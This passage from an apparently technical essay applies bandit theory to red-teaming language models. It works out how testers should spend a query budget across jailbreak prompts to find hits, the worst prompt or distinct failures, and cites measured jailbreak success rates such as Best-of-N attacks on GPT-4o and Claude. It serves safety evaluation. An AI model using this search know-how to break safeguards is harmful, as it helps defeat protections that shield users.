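For *a* = 0, *b* = 0.1 and *n* = 10,000, the formula gives a miss share of 90.6%, so the tester should hit at least 9.4% of the time, or 937 times. Theorem 10 concerns the run strategy without recall. A short calculation shows what this rule would really achieve:

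1. The required run is √(10,000 × 0.1) = 31.6, so the tester waits for 32 hits in a row.
2. No prompt has a hit rate above 0.1, so the chance that a given prompt produces this run is at most 0.1^32. Even with 10,000 prompts, the chance of ever seeing one is below 10^−28. The tester therefore never settles on a prompt.
3. A prompt with hit rate *p* lasts 1/(1 − *p*) pulls on average before its first miss. Averaged over the uniform distribution, this is −ln(0.9)/0.1 = 1.054 pulls.
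4. One of those 1.054 pulls is a miss, so the tester misses on 94.9% of pulls and hits on 5.1%.

That is 509 hits, nine more than a tester would get by using a new prompt for every query. With a bigger budget, the required run gets longer and the actual hit rate stays at 5.1%, while the promised hit rate rises towards 10%.

The other two theorems let the tester return to an earlier prompt, which helps somewhat. Under the rule in Theorem 8, the tester tries at most 32 prompts and then uses the one with the best record. There is a 19% chance that none of them has hit, in which case the tester chooses at random. About 70% of the time, the best record is a single hit followed by a miss, which gives an expected hit rate of 6.6%. The overall hit rate is about 6.4%. Under the rule in Theorem 9, the tester learns for 218 pulls, covering about 207 prompts, and hits about 7.0% of the time.

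These two theorems are explicitly about large budgets, but even a large budget doesn't make them hold. The longest run among many prompts grows only with the logarithm of their number. With 100 million pulls, the rule in Theorem 8 would hit about 7.8% of the time, below the 9.99% the theorem guarantees.

The cause is probably an extra factor in the probability of a long run of hits. When hit rates are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original case, a new prompt gives a run of *s* hits with probability 1/(*s* + 1). When they are uniform between 0 and *b*, the probability is *b*^*s*/(*s* + 1), and *b*^*s* is tiny for long runs. Even when *b* is as high as 0.9, a tester with 10,000 pulls waits for 95 hits in a row and has about a 0.2% chance of ever seeing them. The rule then hits about 61% of the time, compared with 88% in Theorem 10.

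There seems to be no published correction. Wang and colleagues list the run and learning strategies as optimal for top rates below 1. Bonald and Proutière, who found the mistakes in the paper's lower bounds, considered only distributions with hit rates reaching up to 1 and left the rest to future work. Chan and Hu's optimality proof also assumes that the best arms have miss rates arbitrarily close to zero.

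Simple rules can do as well or better. One is to keep the first prompt that hits, which has an expected hit rate of 6.7%, two thirds of the top rate. Another is to give each new prompt 100 queries and keep the first one that hits at least 10 times. About one prompt in eight passes this test, and those that pass have an average hit rate of 8.4%.

| Rule (*b* = 0.1, *n* = 10,000) | Promised hits | Calculated hits |
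|---|---|---|
| New prompt for every query | – | 500 |
| Run strategy without recall (Theorem 10) | 937 | 509 |
| Run strategy with recall (Theorem 8) | 937 | 640 |
| Keep the first prompt that hits | – | 670 |
| Learning strategy (Theorem 9) | 937 | 700 |
| Keep the first prompt with 10 hits in 100 | – | 810 |

The 100-query test does best because it doesn't require an unbroken run of hits. A tester relying on an unbroken run alone would need 14 hits in a row to expect a hit rate of 9.4%, and only about one prompt in 1.5 quadrillion would produce that.

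### Why the lower bound is too low

The lower bound in Theorem 7 has a different weakness, which is that it is far below the regret of every rule in the table. Under the bound, the share of misses is at least (1 − *b*) + (*b* − *a*)√(2/*n*), which in the example means a regret of at least 14 hits. The best rule in the table has a regret of about 190.

Berry and colleagues reuse their argument from the uniform case, in which the tester gets help after one pull of each prompt, so it contains the same mistake about stopping. If a tester could learn each prompt's hit rate after one pull, and stop searching after finding a good one, the regret could be as low as 10 hits.

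This imaginary help gives the tester a much larger advantage when hit rates are low. In the original uniform case, the tester can judge most prompts after a pull or two without help. With a top rate of 0.1, a single pull misses 95% of the time and the tester learns almost nothing from it, while the help reveals the exact hit rate.

To see how much this matters, let *c* be the number of hits lost on each rejected prompt. If the tester accepts any prompt within *t* of the top rate, the same calculation as in the uniform case gives a total regret of about

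*cb*/*t* + *nt*/2,

and the best choice of *t* gives √(2*cbn*). If one pull reveals everything, *c* is 0.05 and the regret is 10 hits. If it takes ten pulls to learn a prompt's hit rate, *c* is 0.5 and the regret is 32. The second figure is not a proven bound, since a tester might drop some prompts sooner, but it shows that the regret depends heavily on how many pulls it takes to judge a prompt.

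### The cost of telling small hit rates apart

Suppose the top rate is 0.01 and the tester wants to know whether a prompt hits at that rate or at half of it. In 100 pulls, a prompt with the top rate averages one hit, and a prompt with half that rate averages half a hit. The first has a 37% chance of no hits and the second has a 61% chance, so 100 pulls are far too few to tell the two rates apart reliably.

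The average evidence from one pull is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a prompt with true hit rate *q*, tested against the possibility that its hit rate is *r*, it is

*D*(*q*, *r*) = *q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)).

For small p*, *D*(p*/2, p*) is about 0.15 p* and *D*(p*, p*/2) is about 0.19 p*. The evidence from each pull is therefore proportional to p*, and the number of pulls needed is proportional to 1/p*. *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* (Malloy, Tang and Nowak, 2012) uses a standard result to convert these values into a minimum number of pulls. Any test with a 5% chance of error in each direction needs an average of at least 17/p* pulls to rule out a prompt with half the top rate, and 14/p* to confirm one with the full top rate. At p* = 0.01, that is about 1,700 and 1,400 pulls. If p* were 1, a single miss would be enough to show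 that a prompt doesn't have the top rate.

Repeating a prompt can start to help before the tester is this certain. When hit rates are uniform between 0 and p*, a new prompt has an expected hit rate of p*/2, and a prompt that has just hit has an expected rate of 2p*/3. Repeating that prompt instead of trying a new one therefore adds an average of p*/6 hits per query. The first hit takes about 2/p* queries, and gaining one extra hit takes another 6/p*, so the budget must be about 8/p* queries before repeating prompts gains one hit on average.

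Testing each prompt properly takes a much larger budget. Giving each prompt 10/p* queries and keeping the first one with at least 10 hits uses about 80/p* queries on the search. The budget must reach about 130/p* before this starts to beat keeping the first prompt that hits.

| Top rate | Pulls to rule out a prompt with half the top rate | Budget at which repeating gains one hit | Budget at which a proper test pays |
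|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 160 | 80 | 1,300 |
| 0.01 | 1,700 | 800 | 13,000 |
| 0.001 | 17,000 | 8,000 | 130,000 |

If the top rate is 0.001 and the tester has 10,000 queries, searching for the best prompt gains little. Using a new prompt for every query would give 5 hits, using a top prompt throughout would give 10, and keeping the first prompt that hits would give about 6.3. These figures assume that hit rates are uniformly distributed between zero and the top rate, so the best prompt is only twice as good as the average one. If a few prompts are far better than the rest, repeating them gains much more.

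### A few good prompts among many useless ones

Chandrasekaran and Karp studied that situation as the "most biased coin" problem. A bag holds an endless supply of coins. A small share *g* land heads with probability *p*₁, and the rest with a lower probability *p*₀. The aim is to find one of the better coins in as few flips as possible, with a chance of being wrong of at most δ. In red-teaming, the better coins are the good prompts.

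Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, assume that the tester knows *g*, *p*₁ and *p*₀. Each prompt has a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly its results suggest that it is good. The ratio starts at 1. A hit multiplies it by *p*₁/*p*₀, and a miss multiplies it by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀). The tester always queries the prompt with the highest ratio, so if every prompt tried so far has fallen below 1, the tester switches to a new one. The search stops when a prompt's ratio reaches (1 − *g*)(1 − δ)/(*g*δ), which means the prompt is good with probability at least 1 − δ. Chandrasekaran and Karp proved that no other rule needs fewer queries on average.

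Suppose one prompt in 1,000 hits 20% of the time, and the others hit 1% of the time because the judge wrongly flags some harmless answers. About one new prompt in 98 hits on its first query, but only 2% of those hits come from good prompts. A single hit therefore no longer proves that a prompt is good, as it did in the earlier example where bad prompts never hit.

In this example, a hit multiplies the ratio by 20 and a miss multiplies it by about 0.81. The tester drops a prompt if its first query misses, or if its first query hits but the next 15 all miss. With δ = 0.05, the tester stops the search when a prompt's ratio reaches about 19,000, which requires at least four hits. The search takes about 6,000 queries on average.

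Malloy and colleagues proved that no rule could do much better. For small *g*, they showed that the average number of queries is at least about

(1/*g*) × ((1 − δ)²/(1 + δ)) × max(1, 1/*D*(*p*₀, *p*₁)),

where the permitted chance of error is δ/(1 + δ), or very nearly δ. Their full formula, which adds a small term for confirming the find, gives about 4,760 queries in the example. The confirmation accounts for fewer than 20 of them. Almost all the cost is in reaching a good prompt and dismissing the bad ones along the way.

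They also showed that a tester who gives every prompt the same number of queries needs about ln(1/*g*) times as many queries in total, which in the example means at least 18,200. Red teams that run every prompt a fixed number of times therefore use more queries than necessary if they only want to find one good prompt.

The upper limit that Chandrasekaran and Karp gave for their own rule is much looser:

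(16/ε²) × ((1 − *g*)/*g* + ln((1 − *g*)(1 − δ)/(*g*δ))),

where ε is half the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀. In the example this is 1.8 million queries, about 300 times what the rule really needs. The formula depends on the squared difference between the two hit rates, which is a good guide when both are near 1/2. When both are small, the results are much less noisy and the formula greatly overstates the cost. The limit that Malloy and colleagues derived for coins on either side of 1/2 is 32 times lower.

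A red team can't realistically know *g*, *p*₁ and *p*₀ in advance, but some errors in estimating them matter less than others. Malloy and colleagues found that overestimating the share of good prompts raises the chance of a wrong choice roughly in proportion to the error, while underestimating it has little effect on the number of queries, so assuming that good prompts are rarer than they seem is safer.

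Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, gave a method that needs none of the three numbers. It runs a search for an assumed share of good prompts and an assumed gap between the rates, then tries other combinations, gradually allowing for rarer prompts and smaller gaps. If Δ is the true gap, the average number of queries is at most a constant times

(1/(*g*Δ²)) × ln(1/(*g*Δ²)) × ln(ln(1/(*g*Δ²))/δ).

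Not knowing the numbers raises the requirement mainly through the first logarithm, which is about 10 in the example. Jamieson and colleagues did not calculate the constant, and the squared gap again makes the formula pessimistic for small hit rates. The increase is much larger if the tester also gives every prompt the same number of queries. For hit rates that are close together and not near 0 or 1, the required number of prompts then grows with the square of 1/(*g*Δ²).

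Real prompts do not fall neatly into two groups. Pilliat extends the analysis to any distribution by ranking prompts from best to worst. To find a prompt in the top share ρ and tell it apart from those around a lower rank ν, the tester needs roughly

max(σ²ν/(ρ × gap²), 1/ρ)

queries, where σ² measures the noise and the gap is the difference in hit rate between the two ranks. The ratio ν/ρ is the number of mediocre prompts for each good one, and 1/ρ is the number of prompts the tester must draw before expecting a good one at all. Pilliat's algorithm achieves this without knowing the distribution, but the proof multiplies the number of queries by more than a billion. Pilliat accepted this to keep the proof simple, and a practical version of the algorithm performed well in simulations.

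Finding a good prompt also helps more here than in the uniform case. In the example with one good prompt in 1,000, a tester who uses 10,000 new prompts expects 102 hits, nearly all of them errors by the judge. A tester who searches for a good prompt and then repeats it gets about 1,000 hits on average, most of them real, even though the search often uses more than half the budget.

Good prompts can be rare and also seldom work, and these two effects multiply the number of queries needed. If one prompt in 1,000 works 1% of the time and the rest work 0.5% of the time, the lower bound from Malloy and colleagues is about 560,000 queries to find one good prompt, which would work only twice as often as the others.

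## Which goal the budget serves

The rules so far all aim for the largest total number of hits, so the tester ends up repeating one prompt. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* describes one of the simplest. With a budget of *n* queries, the tester tries about √*n* prompts once each, then always uses the one with the highest observed hit rate. When hit rates are uniform between 0 and 1, this rule's regret grows no faster than the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 queries, the tester tries 100 prompts and uses the other 9,900 queries to repeat them.

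A red team that needs failing responses for training might want the highest long-run proportion of hits, but most red teams would learn little from thousands of hits on the same weakness. Berry and colleagues noted that the practical objective "may be other than maximizing the long-run proportion of successes", and they left the cost of sampling out of their model. A tester may instead want a single hit, the prompt with the highest hit rate, any prompt that works often enough, or as many different failures as possible. These goals call for different sampling rules, even if prompts are independent.

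### Stopping at the first hit

Sometimes one hit is enough, for example to show that a safeguard can fail. Let μ be the mean hit rate of new prompts and σ² the variance of their hit rates. After a prompt misses once, Bayes' rule gives each possible hit rate *p* a weight proportional to 1 − *p*, and the expected hit rate becomes

(μ − E[*p*²])/(1 − μ) = μ − σ²/(1 − μ).

A miss therefore lowers a prompt's expected hit rate, unless all prompts have the same hit rate. In the uniform case, σ² is 1/12, which gives the fall from 1/2 to 1/3 used earlier. Each further miss lowers the expected rate again for the same reason. Until the first hit, every prompt the tester has tried has only misses, so a fresh prompt always has the best chance on the next query.

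This does not yet prove that using fresh prompts is best over a whole search, since a worse chance now might lead to a better one later. But until the first hit the tester sees only misses, so the rule has nothing to react to, and we can treat its choices as fixed in advance. Suppose *n* queries include *k*₁ with the first prompt, *k*₂ with the second and so on. The chance that they all miss is

E[(1 − *p*)^*k*₁] × E[(1 − *p*)^*k*₂] × … ≥ (1 − μ)^*n*.

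This is Jensen's inequality, and the two sides are equal when each prompt gets one query. Never repeating a prompt therefore gives the best chance of a hit within any budget and the shortest average wait, 1/μ queries.

The expected number of queries to the first hit depends only on the average hit rate. Perez and colleagues' generator averages 3.7%, so the first hit takes about 27 queries, whether a few questions work often or many work occasionally.

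The goal can also change which generator is better. Suppose 5% of one generator's prompts work on 40% of tries and the rest never work, while the hit rates of the other generator's prompts are spread evenly between 0% and 10%. The first generator takes 50 queries on average to produce a hit, and the second takes 20. But over 10,000 queries, a tester who finds a good prompt from the first generator and repeats it gets nearly 4,000 hits, while no rule can average more than 1,000 with the second.

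### When a new prompt costs more than a repeat

The proof assumes that every query uses the same amount of the budget. In practice, a new prompt can use more than a repeat, because a person or an attacker model has to write it. Suppose writing a prompt uses 4 units of the budget and each query uses 1. Suppose also that one prompt in 100 works half the time and the others never work.

If the tester tries each prompt up to *k* times before moving on, the average cost of the first hit is the average cost per prompt divided by the chance that a prompt produces a hit:

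(4 + 0.99*k* + 0.02(1 − 0.5^*k*)) / (0.01(1 − 0.5^*k*)).

| Tries per prompt | Average cost of the first hit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 799 |
| 3 | 799 |
| 4 | 851 |
| 5 | 926 |

Two or three tries per prompt are best, and they use about a fifth fewer units than never repeating. A repeat is worthwhile if its chance of a hit, multiplied by the average number of units needed when starting again with a new prompt, is more than the units the query uses. After one miss, the chance of a hit is 0.25%, so a repeat saves about 2 units on average and uses 1. After two misses, it saves almost exactly what it uses, so two and three tries are nearly tied. After three misses, it saves only half a unit.

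In this example, trying the same prompt a second time becomes worthwhile once writing a new one uses about as much of the budget as one query.

Repeating a prompt helps far more when all hit rates are low. If they are uniform between 0 and 0.1 and the prices are the same, the tester should try each prompt up to 21 times, which cuts the average cost of the first hit from 100 to 30. A single miss is weak evidence against such a prompt, and discarding the prompt then would waste most of what the tester paid. Stopping after three tries would bring the average cost to about 49, so a tester who can't tell which of these two distributions is closer to the truth can't choose the number of tries well.

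### Finding the worst prompt

A red team may want the prompt that breaks the target most reliably, to report it or to check whether a later fix works. From the developer's side this is the worst prompt. Only the final choice counts, so the right measure is simple regret: the top rate minus the hit rate of the prompt the tester chooses when the budget is spent. Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, worked out how fast it can shrink. Leaving out logarithms, the best possible rates are:

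| Tail exponent | Top rate below 1 | Top rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | *n*^(−1/2) | *n*^(−1) |
| Between 1 and 2 | *n*^(−1/2) | *n*^(−1/tail exponent) |
| Above 2 | *n*^(−1/tail exponent) | *n*^(−1/tail exponent) |

If the top rate is below 1, a budget 100 times larger cuts the simple regret to a tenth when the tail exponent is 1, but only to about a third when the exponent is 4.

A rough calculation explains the change at a tail exponent of 2. If the tester draws *K* prompts, about *K* × Δ^(tail exponent) of them have rates within Δ of the top rate, so the best prompt's rate is about *K*^(−1/tail exponent) below the top rate. If the top rate is below 1, ruling out a prompt at distance Δ takes about 1/Δ² queries, so ruling out all the prompts at about that distance takes about *K* × Δ^(tail exponent − 2) queries.

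If the tail exponent is below 2, this number grows as Δ shrinks, and most of the budget goes on telling the best few prompts apart. The tester can try about *n*^(tail exponent/2) prompts, and the best of them is about 1/√*n* below the top rate. If the tail exponent is above 2, most of the budget goes on clearly inferior prompts because there are so many. The tester can try nearly *n* prompts, but the best of them is about *n*^(−1/tail exponent) below the top rate.

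For total hits, the change comes at a tail exponent of 1, because queries on near-worst prompts lose few hits. Carpentier and Valko attribute the difference to the absence of an exploitation phase. A tester who is only looking for the worst prompt can spend the whole budget exploring.

Their algorithm, SiRI, works as follows:

1. Draw about *n*^(tail exponent/2) prompts, multiplied by a small constant, and query each one once. For tail exponents of 2 or more, the number is close to *n*, reduced by a logarithmic factor.
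2. Give each prompt a score equal to its observed hit rate plus a margin that shrinks as it gets more queries.
3. Take the prompt with the highest score and query it as many times as it has been queried already, which doubles its record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget is gone, then choose the prompt with the most queries.

The last step avoids choosing a prompt that was queried only once and got a lucky hit, which would give it an observed hit rate of 100%. According to a poster by Carpentier and Valko with the same title, this step works because, with high probability, one near-best prompt receives more than half of all the queries.

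SiRI's advantage over equal testing is large in theory. If each of *K* prompts gets *n*/*K* queries, the tester can estimate each hit rate to within about √(*K*/*n*). With a tail exponent of 1, the best compromise between trying more prompts and measuring each one accurately is about *n*^(1/3) prompts, which gives a simple regret of about *n*^(−1/3). For a million queries, that is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for SiRI, ignoring constants.

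A rule that is poor for total hits can be good for finding one prompt that rarely misses. With 10,000 queries and hit rates uniform between 0 and 1, dropping every prompt at its first miss gave by far the most misses of the rules compared earlier, but it also lets the tester try about 1,100 prompts. By a rough calculation, the prompt with the longest run of hits has an expected miss rate of about 0.2%. The best rule for total hits, even with an oracle's help, stops after about 71 prompts and keeps one that misses 0.7% of the time.

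Carpentier and Valko saw a similar effect in simulations with tail exponents of 1, 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, which aims to maximize total hits, did well at 1, but slightly worse than SiRI at 2 and much worse at 3.

SiRI has the same problem with low hit rates as Wang and colleagues' algorithm. With 10,000 queries, hit rates uniform between 0 and 0.1, and the constants from Carpentier and Valko's simulations, the tester draws 30 prompts. A prompt that gets an average share of the queries has a margin of about 0.25, more than twice the whole range of hit rates, so the scores mostly reflect how often the tester has used each prompt.

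The tester also needs to know the tail exponent. Carpentier and Valko estimate it by using √*n* queries on *n*^(1/4) prompts and counting how many of them have hit rates close to the best observed. They proved that this barely affects the simple regret for large budgets. But with a budget of 10,000 queries, the estimate relies on only 10 prompts, each tried 10 times. If hit rates are uniform between 0 and 0.1, the tester would see about five hits in total, far too few to estimate the shape of a distribution.

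They suggest the same estimate for rules that maximise total hits. This seems to conflict with the proof, cited by Pilliat, that no rule can adapt its cumulative regret to an unknown distribution. The likely explanation is that their guarantee holds only once the budget reaches a minimum that depends on the unknown distribution.

### Settling for a good-enough prompt

A prompt that works 20% of the time is often as useful as one that works 25% of the time. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting a good enough option, instead of looking for the best one, "satisficing". *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) applies the idea to bandits. In this approach, the tester sets a tolerance *D* and looks for the first prompt whose hit rate is within *D* of the top rate.

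The starting point is Thompson sampling, a widely used bandit rule. Before each query, the tester draws a plausible hit rate for every prompt from the current distribution over that prompt's hit rate, then uses the prompt with the highest draw. If the supply of prompts is unlimited, some untried prompt always gets a higher draw than all the tried ones, so the tester never repeats a prompt. This is ideal for finding a first hit but wastes queries if the goal is to get as many hits as possible.

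Satisficing Thompson sampling changes the choice:

1. For each prompt tried so far, draw a plausible hit rate given its results.
2. Find the earliest prompt whose draw is at least p* − *D*, and query it.
3. If there is no such prompt, query a new one.

The tester keeps using a prompt with a good record, because it usually passes step 2, and moves on from one with a poor record, because it rarely does.

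Russo and Van Roy discount later rewards instead of fixing a budget. A discount of 0.01% per query corresponds roughly to a budget of 10,000 queries. If a single query revealed a prompt's exact hit rate, and hit rates were uniform between 0 and 1, ordinary Thompson sampling would have a regret of 5,000 at this discount, while the satisficing version would have at most 100.

With noisy results, Russo and Van Roy measure the loss against p* − *D* instead of p*. This loss is at most of the order of √(*n*/*s*), where *n* is the effective budget and *s* is the share of prompts that are good enough. If 1% of prompts are good enough and the effective budget is 10,000, the bound is about 1,000 hits, ignoring constants and logarithms. It does not depend on how rare the very best prompts are. They also proved that no rule can improve on this order in the worst case, where the good-enough prompts are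 only slightly better than the rest.

When hit rates are uniform between 0 and 1, the guarantee is too pessimistic. With the best choice of *D*, it bounds regret against the top rate at about *n*^(2/3), while Berry and colleagues' rules achieve √*n*. Russo and Van Roy ran simulations with budgets from about 150 to 36,000 and a tolerance of *D* = 3/√*n*, which is 0.03 for 10,000 queries. They found that regret grew like √*n* but left the proof open. A tester who sets the tolerance this way can settle for less than the best hit rate and still have regret of the same order as under Berry and colleagues' rules.

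If hit rates are uniform between 0 and a low top rate p*, halving the tolerance makes the search about four times as long. The tester needs about p*/*D* prompts to find one within the tolerance *D* of p*. Ruling out a prompt whose hit rate is Δ below p* takes about p*/Δ² queries, which averages about 1/*D* over the prompts outside the tolerance. The whole search therefore takes about p*/*D*² queries.

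If the tester only wants to find a good prompt, the number of hits during the search doesn't matter. When prompts divide clearly into good and useless ones, the likelihood-ratio rule of Chandrasekaran and Karp is optimal for this goal, though it sometimes requires returning to an earlier prompt. Jamieson and colleagues showed that a tester who handles one prompt at a time and never returns to a discarded one can still come within logarithmic factors of the lower bound.

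### Counting distinct failures

A developer usually wants to fix as many weaknesses as possible, so a second example of the same failure is worth little. If every prompt exposes a different failure, the tester should use a new prompt for every query, because repeating a prompt that has hit gains nothing and one that has missed is less likely to hit than a new one.

With 10,000 queries and hit rates uniform between 0 and 0.1, querying each prompt once finds 500 distinct failures on average. The 100-query test, which produced the most total hits in the same example, uses only about eight prompts and so finds about seven distinct failures.

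In practice many prompts expose the same failure, as with the questions about being "invisible" that filled Perez and colleagues' most successful run. The tester then needs to know how likely the next query is to show something new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem when they were breaking German Enigma ciphers. Their estimate of the chance that the next query shows a new failure is

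(number of failures seen exactly once) / (number of queries).

Suppose 1,000 queries produce 40 hits across 20 kinds of failure, 12 of which have appeared only once. The chance that the next query reveals a new kind is then about 1.2%, although the overall hit rate is 4%.

If each query shows a particular failure with probability *q*, the chance that the tester has not seen it after *n* queries is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so it adds *q*(1 − *q*)^*n* to the expected chance of something new. The chance that the tester has seen it exactly once is *nq*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1). Dividing by *n* gives the amount it adds to the expected value of the estimate, *q*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1). These two amounts are nearly equal for every *q*, so the estimate works without the tester knowing how many failures exist or how common they are. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n*.

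The result depends on how the tester groups the hits. If each different wording counts as a separate failure, all 40 hits are unique and the estimate rises to 4%.

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, used the Good–Turing estimate to choose between several sources. Their original problem was to find, within minutes, as many as possible of the rare faults that could bring down a power grid, from more than 100,000 candidates. In red-teaming, the sources could be different generators or attack instructions, each producing a new prompt on every query. Their algorithm, Good-UCB, works as follows:

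1. Query each source once.
2. For each source, count the failures that it has produced once and no other source has produced, and divide by its number of queries.
3. Add a margin of *C*√(ln(4*t*)/*s*), where *t* is the total number of queries so far, *s* is the number for this source, and *C* is a constant.
4. Query the source with the highest sum and update the counts.

The margin protects against abandoning a source too early. It comes from a bound that holds for any distribution of failures, so it is very wide. After 1,000 queries, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the Good–Turing estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth. In the example with an estimate of 1.2%, narrowing this to one point would take about 255,000 queries. The true error is probably much smaller when failures are rare. Bubeck and colleagues' first theorem uses a *C* of about 4.2, but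 their main simulations use 0.5, and a value as low as 0.02 seemed to work better in a simulation with rarer targets.

Bubeck and colleagues compared Good-UCB with an oracle that always picks the source with the highest chance of showing something new. This strategy is optimal if no two sources can produce the same failure, but it may not be if sources overlap. In their counterexample, the first source always produces failure A. The second produces A or B with probability 0.4 each and otherwise nothing, and the third does the same with A and C. With two queries, the oracle starts with the first source and finds an average of 1.4 distinct failures. Querying the second and third sources once each finds an average of 1.44.

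Bubeck and colleagues proved that when sources don't overlap, Good-UCB falls behind the oracle by at most about a constant times √(*Kt* ln *t*) failures, where *K* is the number of sources and *t* is the number of queries. With seven sources and 10,000 queries, the full formula allows a shortfall of about 19,000 failures, which is more than the number of queries. The real shortfall doesn't keep growing with the budget, because a failure the tester missed by choosing the wrong source can still be found later. When the goal is total hits, the tester can't make up for a query used on a poor prompt.

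In a more informative comparison, each source draws evenly from its own large pool of *N* possible outputs. In one example, failures make up 51.2% of the first pool, and the share halves with each further source, down to 0.8% for the seventh. The oracle needs about 14.6*N* queries to bring the undiscovered failures down to 0.8% of every pool, while cycling through the sources in turn needs 29.1*N*. Good-UCB matches the oracle when *N* is large. In simulations with smaller pools, it was clearly slower than the oracle but much faster than equal sampling.

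### Hits that lose value with repetition

A third case falls between counting every hit and counting only the first: repeated hits gradually become less useful. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2022) studies arms whose average reward falls by up to a fixed amount *d* with each use and stays the same when they are not used. Its examples include advertisements that lose their effect as people see them again. In red-teaming, the reward would be the hit rate multiplied by the value of another hit.

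They assume initial rewards uniform between 0 and 1, and proved that the worst-case regret is of the order of

max(*d*^(1/3) × *n*, √*n*).

The first term comes from repeated searching. Suppose the tester accepts any prompt within *t* of the top. Finding one takes about 1/*t* tries, and it stays acceptable for about *t*/*d* queries. Searching therefore adds about *d*/*t*² to the loss per query, and using the prompt adds about *t*. The sum is smallest when *t* is about *d*^(1/3).

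With 10,000 queries and a decay of 0.001 per use, the tester should replace the prompt about every 100 queries. Regret is then on the order of 1,000, ten times the √*n* expected without decay. Decay is harmless only below about *n*^(−3/2) per use, or one millionth in this case.

Decay doesn't cause this problem when the set of arms is limited, because it also lowers the best result anyone could achieve. Earlier work had shown that regret in that case grows no faster than it would without decay. With an unlimited supply, there is always a fresh prompt close to the best possible, so the result against which regret is measured never falls.

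Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a tester keeps a prompt as long as an optimistic estimate of its current value is above the threshold, and otherwise discards it for good. The estimate assumes the fastest possible decay. For testers who don't know how fast value decays, Kim and colleagues gave a version with a regret of at most about max(*d*^(1/3) × *n*, *n*^(3/4)).

A follow-up by the same team, *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2024), relaxes these assumptions. It limits only the total decay over the whole test, so a prompt can lose most of its value at once. The tester now checks each prompt's recent results over several time spans and drops the prompt if its results over any span look too poor. If initial rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the total decay *V* is large enough to matter, the regret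 is of the order of *V*^(1/3) × *n*^(2/3).

When the total decay is comparable to the budget, this grows in proportion to *n*. No rule can then improve on using a new prompt for every query by more than a constant factor. Using a new prompt each time is also the best rule for finding distinct failures when each prompt exposes its own failure, because a prompt then has no value after its first hit.

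### The rules side by side

The table assumes independent prompts and, except in the second row, equal costs for new prompts and repeats.

| Goal | Rule | Relevance of the √*n* bound |
|---|---|---|
| Most hits in total | Search until a prompt is good enough for the remaining budget, then repeat it | Applies directly: at least about √(2*n*) misses if hit rates are uniform between 0 and 1 |
| First hit, new prompts cost more | Repeat while the chance of a hit times the cost of starting again exceeds the price of a query | None |
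| First hit, equal costs | Never repeat a prompt | None: the average wait is 1/μ, whatever the shape of the distribution |
| Worst prompt | Draw many prompts and concentrate queries on the most promising (SiRI) | Misleading: a rule that meets the bound stops searching too early |
| Good-enough prompt | Keep the first prompt that seems to be within the tolerance (satisficing Thompson sampling) | Suggests a tolerance of about 1/√*n* if the tester also wants many hits |
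| Distinct failures, one per prompt | Never repeat a prompt | Misleading: a rule that meets the bound mostly repeats known failures |
| Distinct failures, several sources | Query the source with the most left to find (Good-UCB) | None: missed failures remain available |
| Hits that lose value | Replace a prompt when its value falls below a threshold | Holds only if the loss per use is below about *n*^(−3/2) |

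## What measured success rates say about the assumed distribution

The calculations so far rest on assumed distributions of hit rates. In some, the rates are uniform up to a maximum, and in others there are a few good prompts among many useless ones. The choice of distribution determines how much a tester can gain by repeating a good prompt. Researchers have now measured enough attacks to check these assumptions, although most published figures describe a different distribution from the one in the bandit problem.

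### Requests and rewordings

A red team often starts from a public list of harmful requests, such as HarmBench or AdvBench, and tries each request in many versions. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which a program randomly changes a request's spelling and capitalisation, sends the result to the target, and repeats this with new changes until it gets a hit or has made *N* tries. Each version counts as a rewording, even if only its spelling is different. With up to 10,000 tries per request, the method got at least one hit for 89% of 159 HarmBench requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

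Hit rates vary both between requests and between rewordings of the same request. If a tester is attacking one particular request, the arms are its rewordings, so only the variation between rewordings belongs in the bandit's rate distribution *F*.

An overall hit rate mixes the two. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) describes a run of the same method on Llama 3 8B, with 5,000 rewordings of each of 159 requests and one answer per rewording. Of the 795,000 answers, 26,946 (3.4%) were hits. This figure is as ambiguous as Perez and colleagues' 3.7%, and it also doesn't show whether the hits came mainly from a few easy requests or from a few good rewordings of each request.

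Let *q* be the average hit rate over all rewordings of one request. If every try uses a new rewording, the request survives *N* tries with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, however much the rewordings differ from each other. The wait until a first hit likewise depends only on the average. A graph of broken requests against *N* can therefore help estimate how *q* varies across requests, but not how hit rates vary among rewordings of one request.

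### A power law from the hardest requests

Hughes and colleagues found that their graphs roughly followed a power law:

−ln(share of requests broken) ≈ constant × *N*^(−*b*).

Once most requests are broken, the left side nearly equals the share still unbroken. Fitting this curve to the first 1,000 text tries predicted the success rate at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

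*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how a mix of easy and hard requests produces a power law, even though each request's chance of surviving *N* tries, (1 − *q*)^*N*, falls exponentially. Suppose the hit rate *q* is uniform between 0 and 0.1 across requests. A request with the average rate of 0.05 has only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 tries. But about 10% of all requests survive 100 tries and 1% survive 1,000, because some have hit rates very close to zero. The share of requests that survive therefore falls only in proportion to 1/*N*.

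More generally, if the density of *q* near zero is about *C* × *q*^(*b* − 1), the share still unbroken after many tries is about

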